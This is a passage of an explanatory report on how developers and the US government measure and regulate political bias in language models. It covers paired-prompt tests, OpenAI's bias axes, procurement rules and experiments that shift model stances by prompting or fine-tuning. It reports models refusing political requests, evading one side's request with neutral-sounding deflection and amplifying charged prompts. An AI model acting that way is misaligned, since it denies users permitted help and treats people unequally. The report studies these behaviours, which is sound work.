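Anthropic measures neutrality by giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and comparing the answers. For example, one request might be about Democratic healthcare policy and the other about Republican healthcare policy. The company had done this by hand since February 2025. In November 2025 it published an automated version with 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes, evaluations of evidence and questions about what the model would support.

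Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers on three criteria. The main one is even-handedness. A pair passes if both answers are helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The other two criteria are whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives and whether the model refuses the request. The table gives the results for the six models. It shows a limit instead of an exact score where Anthropic reported only that a model scored lower than others.

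| Model | Developer's system prompt | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as about equal. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because both Claude models ran with a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic used system prompts where they were publicly available, and says they can appreciably affect the result. Gemini's score is therefore more impressive, and GPT-5 might have done better with ChatGPT's usual instructions.

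Even the best model acknowledged the other side in fewer than half of its answers. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a user who asks for a persuasive essay usually doesn't want the rebuttal. But this test of even-handedness doesn't require balance within each answer, so a model can pass by writing two wholly one-sided essays, provided they are equally good.

As graders, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed in 94% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed in 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed in only 85%. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. The six models' average pass rate was about 90%, and two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The model graders' agreement was about ten points higher than that.

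Anthropic also compared the graders' overall scores for each model. Sonnet 4.5's scores correlated with GPT-5's at 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing perspectives. With only six models, one of them far below the rest, these correlations depend heavily on that one model. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, and an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers 250 prompts, explains why. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded neutral but avoided the request by saying that the issue is complex and that people disagree. It also passed some pairs in which one side got clearly better arguments. Claude failed both kinds. Llama's 66% therefore partly reflects Anthropic's view that politely avoiding one side's request doesn't treat the two sides equally. That view is reasonable, but a developer that valued reticence more highly could reject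 it.

Anthropic lists several limits of its evaluation. The topics come mainly from current US politics and all count equally, whatever their importance to voters. Each test is one short prompt and one answer, so it cannot detect a model that shifts politically over a long conversation. Anthropic also accepts that other measures of political bias "might show quite different results", and the results of other measures do differ.

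### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that ChatGPT should be objective by default and help users explore several perspectives. The company rejects the multiple-choice compass tests that researchers use to measure political lean because, it says, most users never ask ChatGPT to pick an option or state its beliefs.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, taken from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five prompts with different slants: charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks how the border relates to security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal prompt calls border policy racist and mentions dying children, and the charged conservative prompt describes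 an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, then scores each answer on five axes.

- User invalidation is dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- User escalation is echoing and amplifying the slant of the prompt.
- Personal political expression is presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
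- Asymmetric coverage is emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one.
- Political refusal is declining a political question without a good reason.

The final score runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, its older models, and says that bias is about 30% lower in GPT-5. A score of 0.138 is an average severity under a strict rubric, not the share of answers that were biased, and even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

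OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Most of those answers concern recipes, code and homework, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a week's sample of US conversations with Claude, 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues and 0.51% on elections or voting. If ChatGPT's users were similar and all the biased answers were political, then as a rough estimate, 0.01% of all answers would be about 0.2% of the broadly political ones. If all the biased answers were about elections or voting, it would be about 2% of the answers on those subjects. Both shares are small, but the second is about 200 times OpenAI's figure.

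Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. Across model families, charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative prompts did. This is the evaluation's most informative result about political lean because it has a direction. A model that already leans left might readily amplify an angry liberal question but add caveats to an angry conservative one.

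OpenAI's result seems to conflict with the audit described earlier, in which models' answers shifted much further for a conservative asker than for a liberal one. But that audit measured how far a model's choices moved from a left-leaning starting point, while OpenAI measured how one-sided or heated an answer became. The same left lean could produce both results, because a left-leaning model has more room to move right when it must pick an option and is less likely to resist a liberal prompt that matches its lean.

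The prompts could also explain the asymmetry. *Can They Fix Chatbot Bias?*, a commentary republished by the National Education Policy Center, objects that adding bias to a question changes the question. In the border prompts, for example, the neutral liberal version is about why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the neutral conservative version is about the costs of an open border, so good answers to them would have different content. If OpenAI's charged liberal prompts are more provocative than its charged conservative ones, the models could have reacted to the provocation rather than the politics.

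### Meta's claims for Llama 4

Meta came closest to describing its work as changing its model's political lean. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics (Axios, *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows*, 2025) and that it wanted to remove this bias. Gizmodo reported that Meta blamed the bias on the training data available on the internet and had not disclosed the data it used for Llama 4.

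Meta's diagnosis is the shared-default explanation, and it fits the surplus of left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues counted in open training collections. But Meta has an obvious interest in blaming the internet rather than its own choices, and a statement in a release note is much weaker evidence than those counts.

Meta's announced results mostly concern willingness to answer. EMARKETER's *Meta steers Llama 4 away from left-leaning answers, loosens topic restrictions* reports that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social issues, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and that Meta called the remaining refusals "dramatically more balanced". Seven months later, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest refusal rate of the six models in Anthropic's test, at 9%, and by far the lowest even-handedness. The two companies used different prompts, and Anthropic's include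 requests for jokes and persuasive essays, which models may refuse more often than plain questions. Both refusal rates can therefore be correct, because a model's refusal rate depends on the prompts used.

Meta also said that Llama 4's answers had a political lean comparable to that of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Even if that is right on average, the two can still take different stances on individual issues. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok voted very differently on Barmettler's Swiss referenda.

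Critics objected to the aim as well as the evidence. The experts Axios consulted saw an attempt to please the political right more than to pursue neutrality. 404 Media pointed out that Meta worried specifically about left-leaning bias, while a large body of research has found that AI systems discriminate by race, gender and nationality.

### Later scores for Claude

Anthropic has kept running its paired-prompt test on new models, and the scores have risen close to the maximum. In April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 scored 95%, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*. Claude Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, according to its June 2026 system card, a report on pre-release tests. Sonnet 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 and refused 4.7% of requests.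 All three models were more even-handed when they reasoned at length before answering, whereas in 2025 Anthropic had found no significant benefit. Small differences between reports mean little, because by the time of the Sonnet 5 report Anthropic had changed how it graded some answers, which slightly altered the older models' scores.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, provides the most useful result because it includes scores without a system prompt. These scores separate the effect of training from that of instructions. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%. If the score is the share of the 1,350 pairs that passed, about 46 more pairs passed than for Mythos 5.

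Anthropic traced the improvement to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Training made the model write more evenly for both sides in these two genres, which could have happened without a change in its political leanings on abortion or taxes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than its predecessor, Opus 5. By October, the reported score for all three 5.5 models was 99%. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, describes a small independent check in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site gave Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts, and a judge model from another company passed between 34 and 36 of them. This agrees with Anthropic's figure but can't confirm it, because a model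 that fails 8% of the time would still pass all 36 pairs about once in twenty attempts.

With scores at 99%, the test has also nearly stopped distinguishing good models from better ones. Developers would need harder prompts, longer conversations or a stricter grader to find the remaining differences.

### A perfect score and a complete lean

These scores reveal little about a model's stances, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer has trained a model, M, to write equally good material for whichever side the user requests. M writes four well-sourced paragraphs in favour of a higher minimum wage for one user, and four equally good paragraphs against it for another. When someone asks whether it would support the rise, M lays out both cases and declines to choose. It does the same on all 100 topics of a paired-prompt test and scores 100%. A researcher then turns the same 100 topics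 into forced choices, and M picks the left-wing option every time.

In a simplified form of the test, let q_L(t) and q_R(t) be the quality of the help that a model gives to the left and the right on topic t, and let δ be the largest difference that the grader tolerates. The even-handedness score over N topics is the share of topics on which the difference is small enough:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|q_L(t) - q_R(t)| \le \delta\,\big]$$

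Let c(t) be the model's forced choice on the topic, −1 for the left option and +1 for the right. The lean is the average choice:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c(t)$$

For M, E is 1 and F is −1, the furthest left that a model can be. The choice c(t) doesn't appear in the formula for E, so any lean is compatible with any even-handedness score. The user chooses the side in a paired prompt, and the test measures how well the model carries out the request. A model that picks the left option on 50 topics and the right on the other 50 has no lean, but its even-handedness is zero if it writes full essays for the left and bullet points for the right. E also doesn't depend on the sign of the difference, so a low score alone, such as Llama 4's 66%, doesn't show which side got the worse responses and isn't evidence that the model favours the left.

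Commercial models show a milder version of the same contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest even-handedness score in Anthropic's 2025 test, at 97%, and Grok 4 was one point behind. Yet Sakhawat and colleagues found Gemini about six points further left than Grok on the economic axis of the Political Compass. Similar even-handedness scores therefore don't guarantee a similar lean, though two models can't establish how common such differences are, and the tests ran under different settings.

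OpenAI's evaluation mixes reticence and even-handedness, with a similar result. M would score very well because it never voices an opinion and always covers both sides. A model that freely gave opinions, half of them conservative and half liberal, would have no lean but would still lose marks for personal political expression. A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally would also lose marks, because the evaluation penalizes escalation in either direction.

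Character training has the same limitation, since the reward depends on what the model writes. If one version of a model has no political preferences and another has strong ones it never expresses, but both write the same answers, they earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't push the second version to become like the first, though training may still shift its stances as a side effect. Whether a model that sounds neutral still has a political lean is a question for research on its internal activity.

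The developers' tests provide some evidence about stances, mainly where the user leaves the side open. If a model answers a neutral question about the minimum wage with arguments from only one side, its lean is affecting what people read, and OpenAI's asymmetric-coverage axis can detect that. If the answer is balanced, the model may have no lean, or it may have one but not express it. To learn whether modest training changes a model's stances, researchers have to ask for them before and after the training, because a higher score on either company's test is not evidence of such a change.

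Developers could answer that a stance which appears only in forced choices doesn't matter, because real users rarely force one. Anthropic's figures partly support this, since requests about whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations in its October sample. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much likelier to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in judicial races and ballot measures, where voters often know little about the options. A reticent model can still decline to choose, but one that gives in under pressure would need a stance. How often users ask also doesn't matter for the question of why models agree, because forced choices, though artificial, elicit the answers whose similarity needs explaining.

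### Developers as their own examiners

In both evaluations, the company that sells the model defined neutrality, wrote the prompts, chose the grader and published the result. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, argues that OpenAI never defines "bias". OpenAI's axes target certain behaviours, such as acting as if the model had political opinions or amplifying a user's emotional language. Edwards's description is fair, though OpenAI would probably consider the five axes its definition. The Decoder notes that the framework reflects OpenAI's internal definitions and mainly covers US English. OpenAI says early results from other regions show similar patterns.

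Another complaint about automated graders comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model was "Claude evaluating Claude" with little or no human supervision. He was discussing the safety tests in general, but the objection applies especially to politics. If graders and graded models learned from the same web, they may have similar standards for which arguments are strong and which words are neutral, so both could rate as adequate an essay that a conservative reader would find feeble. Using GPT-5 as a second grader protects against Claude favouring itself, but not against a lean that both models share. Agreement among graders is therefore weak evidence of fairness, for the same reason that agreement among chatbots is weak evidence about the minimum wage.

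The companies reply mainly by being open about their tests. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat its test. It also reported that two competitors had scored above Claude, which a rigged test would not be expected to show, and it concedes that political bias has no agreed definition. OpenAI published its axes and some example prompts. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* reports that OpenAI's researchers said they wanted to help other companies build similar evaluations, and that the public probably perceives more bias than they had measured.

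Outside testers have been more critical. Days after OpenAI published its evaluation, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, objected that it had gotten biased answers from ChatGPT with prompts that were not emotionally charged. For instance, it complained that ChatGPT blamed Republicans for both the 2025 government shutdown, when they held the majority, and the 2013 one, when MRC describes them as the minority. A few examples chosen by a critic can't show how often ChatGPT gives biased answers, and the two shutdowns may have had different causes. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a much larger test by the company Forum AI, in which four leading chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Because that figure combines three faults, it can't be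 compared with the developers' bias scores.

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes the most relevant comparison, which the Washington Post ran. The newspaper put more than two dozen policy questions to several models, limited each answer to 30 words, and had a reporter record whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. It endorsed single-payer health care and the abolition of the electoral college. Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still took a wholly left-leaning position more often than a right-leaning one.

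OpenAI replied that it could not replicate the findings and that it builds ChatGPT to be objective by default. Anthropic said that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, where Claude has more space for context. The Post used its own system prompt, and its 30-word limit pushes a model towards a single answer. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words almost every time. The Post asked each question five times and had an OpenAI model classify the answers. That model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

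Gemini gave both sides even on whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and no other model offered an argument for conquest. One drawback of training a model hard for balance on thick questions is that it may also give both sides on questions that most people consider closed. Schaul notes that many scholars think political neutrality is impossible, because a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side.

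The questions came from an earlier study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who asked 10,000 Americans whether chatbots' answers seemed slanted. People preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views. Such panels come close to what Stray's definition requires, and they would remove the objection that developers use their own models to grade their own work. But they would not reveal a model's stances any better than the automated graders do, because people can also judge only what the model writes.

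## The US government's demand for ideologically neutral models

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. The order doesn't regulate chatbots sold to the public, but a company that builds its government and consumer products on one model might change both to keep a federal contract. If the models' shared political lean had disappeared after the government objected, that would suggest it was a default that developers hadn't bothered to change.

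### Two principles

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". One of these, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to put accurate history, science and objectivity first, and to admit when the evidence is patchy or conflicting.

The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily find them.

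The order's description of DEI includes both the distortion of facts about race or sex and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. How much systemic racism explains income gaps is a thick question, so a definition of neutrality that treats the concept as a distortion favors one side of it.

The order's examples are easier to defend. One company's model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, which people of any politics can recognise as an error. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. None of these concerns taxes, wages or health care, and the order attributes the first to deliberate training. Its main target seems to be heavy-handed design rather than the broad political lean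 that the surveys measure.

### What vendors must document

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Its memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, or M-26-04 for short, repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, "woke" appears only in the order's title, and the rest reads like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts.

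Agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

For riskier uses, an agency can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training done abroad and the vendor's own bias tests. The budget office's example of a bias test is comparing pairs of prompts on political topics. Anthropic had published its paired-prompt test a month earlier, so the government may have been following the developers' lead on this point.

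The budget office gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying procedures. New contracts had to include the principles immediately. Agencies should add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and before extending a contract at the latest. Agencies should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. In that case, the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. The memorandum exempts national security systems and models obtained under free open-source licences, and it expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

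These requirements are lighter than the order's title suggests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the guidance does not ban any particular model and that many developers already publish some of the required information. A vendor that breaks a material contract term still risks termination, suspension from federal contracting or liability under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

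### Whether the rule covers an absorbed lean

A developer that trains on the web without regard to politics hasn't intentionally encoded a partisan judgement, in the ordinary sense of those words. Yet the studies of training text suggest that much of models' political lean comes from such training. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) makes the same point about biased data. On the plainest reading, then, the duty on developers doesn't cover a lean that a model absorbs from its training text.

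"Encode" means putting something in, so it's a stretch to apply it to developers who leave a lean uncorrected, even if they know about the lean by now and releasing the model anyway is arguably a choice. A better argument is that the order requires models to be neutral tools without mentioning intent, and a model that leans left isn't neutral, however it came to lean. But the same sentence forbids only manipulating responses, and "manipulation" is an odd word for a statistical habit. The budget office copied the wording into M-26-04 without resolving the ambiguity.

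The exception for judgements that users can readily find narrows the duty further. The order told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations. On its own, the exception would let a developer sell an openly progressive or conservative model, though such a model would hardly be nonpartisan. The exception also protects ordinary neutrality training. Anthropic makes a deliberate judgement about which questions are contested when it trains Claude to withhold its views on abortion, but it has published that judgement.

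### How agencies have applied it

Agencies have since written three rather different standards. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter of 8 May to its contracting officers, has the strictest wording on neutrality. Its contract clause bars a system's default behaviour from consistently helping or harming any party, ideology or point of view. The clause applies whatever the source of the bias, so it covers a political lean that a model absorbed in training. Contractors must test for bias, with prompt pairs where feasible, and correct, at no extra cost, any material bias the department finds. If they fail to, the department can withhold payment.

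Default behaviour is what the model does when the user hasn't requested a particular perspective. The clause therefore regulates the political lean a model shows by default, not the stances it would take if forced to choose. Taken literally, the clause is impossible to satisfy, because it requires truthful answers but forbids disadvantaging a viewpoint, and a truthful answer about whether vaccines cause autism does disadvantage one. Contractors will have to decide for themselves which questions have a factual answer.

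The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, tightened its wording and then retreated. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles. The June draft removed the reference to efforts and required them to ensure compliance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. It also banned intentionally embedding partisan judgements through methods such as "training data selection, fine-tuning" and system prompts, according to Venable (2026), another law firm. Because it named training data selection, the June draft came closer to addressing the political lean of web text than any other federal text that still required intent. But a developer that filtered documents for quality and unintentionally kept more left-leaning ones would not have broken the rule.

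Both industry and civil liberties groups objected. The software trade association BSA wanted the duty limited to commercially reasonable efforts, and it wanted widely available tests used instead of undisclosed government ones. The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three allied organisations called the principles ill-defined and urged the GSA to remove them.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA dropped the explicit neutrality rule, which banned embedding partisan judgements, but kept most of the truth-seeking principle. Contractors must still use "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Such a test could detect a political lean that a model has absorbed,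 but contractors no longer have an explicit duty to remove it.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of EPIC's allies, supported testing for bias but said "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

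The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October 2026, seven months after the budget office's deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates for requesting documents from vendors and writing the principles into contracts. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the language to the risk of the purchase.

### Vendors as their own assessors

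Hickok, who works at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objects that M-26-04 lets vendors assess their own compliance. The budget office set no minimum level of detail for the cards, so a vendor can answer in generalities. An earlier memorandum on buying AI requires independent evaluation, but M-26-04 doesn't repeat the requirement for language models. Users' complaints mostly go to the vendor, which then decides whether to act on them. Hickok's criticism about complaints is a little too strong, because M-26-04 also tells agencies to give their own staff a way to report violations, though members of the public have no equivalent.

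Existing contracts leave a larger gap. In September 2025 xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. Unless an agency amends that contract early, it could run without the new terms until March 2027, about 15 months into the 24 that M-26-04 is due to last. Hickok and other campaigners told the budget office that Grok already violated the order, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but the administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok had found no sign of them by March 2026.

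The order states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models function. It told the budget office to allow for technical limits, avoid being too prescriptive and let vendors try different methods. M-26-04 adds a practical reason for this light approach, which is that agencies often buy models through resellers and integrators, who may know little about the training and cannot change it.

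Documents are also politically safer than verdicts, because if officials decided which answers about abortion were neutral, each new administration could redefine neutrality for every vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another of EPIC's allies, told Will that even the pared-back GSA clause leaves some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor". Hickok wants more outside checking, while the civil liberties groups fear official judgements about ideology. Public tests by people who neither sell models nor hold office, such as panels drawn from both political sides, would partly satisfy both.

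The documentary approach has also produced little new evidence about models' stances. Agencies mainly collect the developers' own scores, which measure even-handedness and reticence.

### What the timing shows

The table sets the government's actions beside the developers' work.

| Date | US government | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | | Anthropic adds political traits to Claude's training |
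| February 2025 | | Anthropic starts comparing paired prompts by hand |
| April 2025 | | Meta releases Llama 4, promising less left-leaning bias |
| July 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14319 | |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI publishes its bias evaluation |
| November 2025 | | Anthropic publishes its automated paired-prompt test |
| December 2025 | Budget office issues M-26-04 | |
| March 2026 | Agencies' deadline; first GSA draft | |
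| April 2026 | | Anthropic reports 95% and 96% for two new Claude models |
| May 2026 | Energy Department issues its clause | |
| October 2026 | GSA clause takes effect; Pentagon issues templates | Anthropic's reported score reaches 99% |

The executive order Trump signed in July 2025 can't account for all of AI developers' progress toward political neutrality. Anthropic began training for neutrality about a year and a half before the order. Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro by then, and that model's even-handedness score was close to the maximum and the highest in Anthropic's first published comparison.

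The order may still have had an effect, since companies may have worked faster once contracts were at stake. Political pressure on them began before the order, and critics had already accused Meta in April 2025 of trying to please the right. The published scores are not enough to determine the order's effect, because the automated test appeared four months after it and there is no series of earlier scores for comparison. Since then, Anthropic has changed its models, how its graders treat some answers, and how long the models reason before answering, and any of these changes can affect a score.

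A better estimate would compare developers that sell to US agencies with developers that don't. If V is the average score of the first group and C that of the second, the estimated effect of the order is

$$(V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

If the vendors' score rose from 90% to 98% while other developers' rose from 85% to 91%, six of the vendors' eight points would be attributed to general improvement and two to the order. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without the order. Chinese developers are a poor comparison group, though an obvious one, because they answer to a different government and may train on text from American chatbots.

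Comparing topics within the same models would avoid some of these problems. The order focuses on race and sex and never mentions taxes or the minimum wage. If it changed models' stances, forced-choice answers about race and sex should have changed most between older and newer models. The result would be less clear if a developer retrained its model on every political topic at once, but a shift limited to the subjects the order covers would be hard to explain without the order.

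Even proof that the federal demand changed models' political stances would reveal little about how deep their agreement is, because outsiders don't know how far the stances moved or how much training the developers used. A company could also comply without any retraining, by rewriting its system prompt or sending documents it already had. A lean that persists is equally weak evidence that the agreement is deep. In 2026, after both the order and M-26-04, the Washington Post found that OpenAI's model still gave only left-leaning arguments in most of its short answers. The lean could be hard to train away, but the federal rules gave OpenAI no clear duty to remove a lean the model had absorbed, so it may not have tried.

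The direct financial stakes were small for some vendors. OpenAI charged $1 under its federal contract. The GSA's final clause limits a vendor's liability for removal costs to 25% of the affected order, which would be about ten cents at xAI's price. The prospect of larger contracts later and good relations with the government are probably stronger incentives. Crowell & Moring note that the federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services and that its rules can change how companies develop products.

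The government's demand for neutrality creates a new common cause of agreement among AI models. According to Hickok, the government's AI platform, USAI.gov, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft as vendors, and xAI has its own contract. If all their chatbots start giving similarly balanced answers about immigration, the shared customer may explain it, just as shared web text may explain the earlier political lean. The effect could extend to companies that don't sell to the government if they train on those chatbots' answers. Models released before July 2025 are free of this influence, so they are worth retesting before their developers withdraw them.

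## How much training it takes to move political stances

Researchers can test how easily a model's political stances move by choosing how much prompting or training to use and measuring how far the stances shift. These experiments are needed because public scores and procurement rules give little information about how much training a developer used.

The amount of prompting needed to shift a model's political stances is hard to compare with the amount of fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and prompting doesn't. Experiments also need a control model fine-tuned on nonpolitical data, since any further training can change a model's answers.

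### Prompts and personas

A few words in the prompt can shift a model's political answers without any training. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass test while playing 200,000 invented characters, such as a French filmmaker interested in cultural diplomacy. Most results stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, but models with at least 70 billion weights still reached 37% to 49% of the compass, compared with 14% to 35% for models with 7 or 8 billion.

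The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" to every character, and all seven models moved in that direction. Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.7 points right on the economic axis and 7.2 points towards authority on the social axis (each axis is 20 points long). The label "left-libertarian" moved it only 1.0 and 1.9 points the other way, perhaps because it was already on that side.

Three of the four smaller models moved right on economics when the label was "left-libertarian". Qwen2.5 7B moved 2.8 points right, further than the 1.6 points it moved for "right-authoritarian". This may be because "libertarian" on its own usually suggests free markets in American English, and the word may have influenced small models more than "left" did.

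Rewording the instructions gives a rough measure of the noise. For Llama 3.1 70B, rewording moved the average position by 0.7 points, about a twelfth of the distance that the right-authoritarian label moved it. For Mistral 7B, rewording moved it by 1.6 points, more than the 1.4 points that the left-libertarian label moved it. So a shift of a point or two on the compass can be a real response in one model and noise in another.

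These results show that models can express a wide range of politics on request. They show less about how firmly models hold their default politics, which return as soon as the label is gone. An actor who plays a tyrant convincingly can still have strong democratic convictions. Researchers have to change a model's weights to find out how easily its default moves.

### From partisan text to a simulated assembly

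The early fine-tuning experiments used large datasets. In 2024, Rozado moved GPT-3.5 Turbo to the right with nearly 32,000 pieces of text. The same year, Chen and colleagues built a more systematic dataset of about 6,000 questions on six topics, including crime, race and the economy, with each question paired with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. They found that training on one topic also changed a model's stances on others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes and reuses this dataset.

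These experiments pushed models towards one side, whereas Mazeika and colleagues aimed for the views of a cross-section of the public. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play Americans whose age, occupation, income and other details came from census data. Each simulated citizen was equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican. Six of them voted on each question, choosing between two outcomes.

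Mazeika and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the split in the votes. If a share p of the citizens chose outcome o₁ over o₂ on question q, the training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log P(o_1 \mid q) \;-\; (1-p)\log P(o_2 \mid q)$$

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. If four of the six citizens prefer a carbon tax to the alternative, p is 0.67, and the loss is lowest when the model also picks the tax 67% of the time. A second term penalised changes to the model's internal activity on ordinary text, to protect its other abilities.

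After two training passes through 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6% of 2,550 questions that were not in the training set, up from 73.2% before training. This was a net change of about 17 answers in every 100.

The held-out questions are a weak test of Mazeika and colleagues' claim that the new preferences generalise beyond the training data, because they were new pairings of the same 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model could learn roughly where the assembly ranked it and work out the new pairings from that. A harder test would use policies that never appeared in training. Mazeika and colleagues report a visible reduction in political bias on their map of 150 policy proposals, but they give no figure for it. The training target was also another language model's estimate of what Americans think, which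 may differ from what a real assembly would decide.

### Two hundred answers about economics

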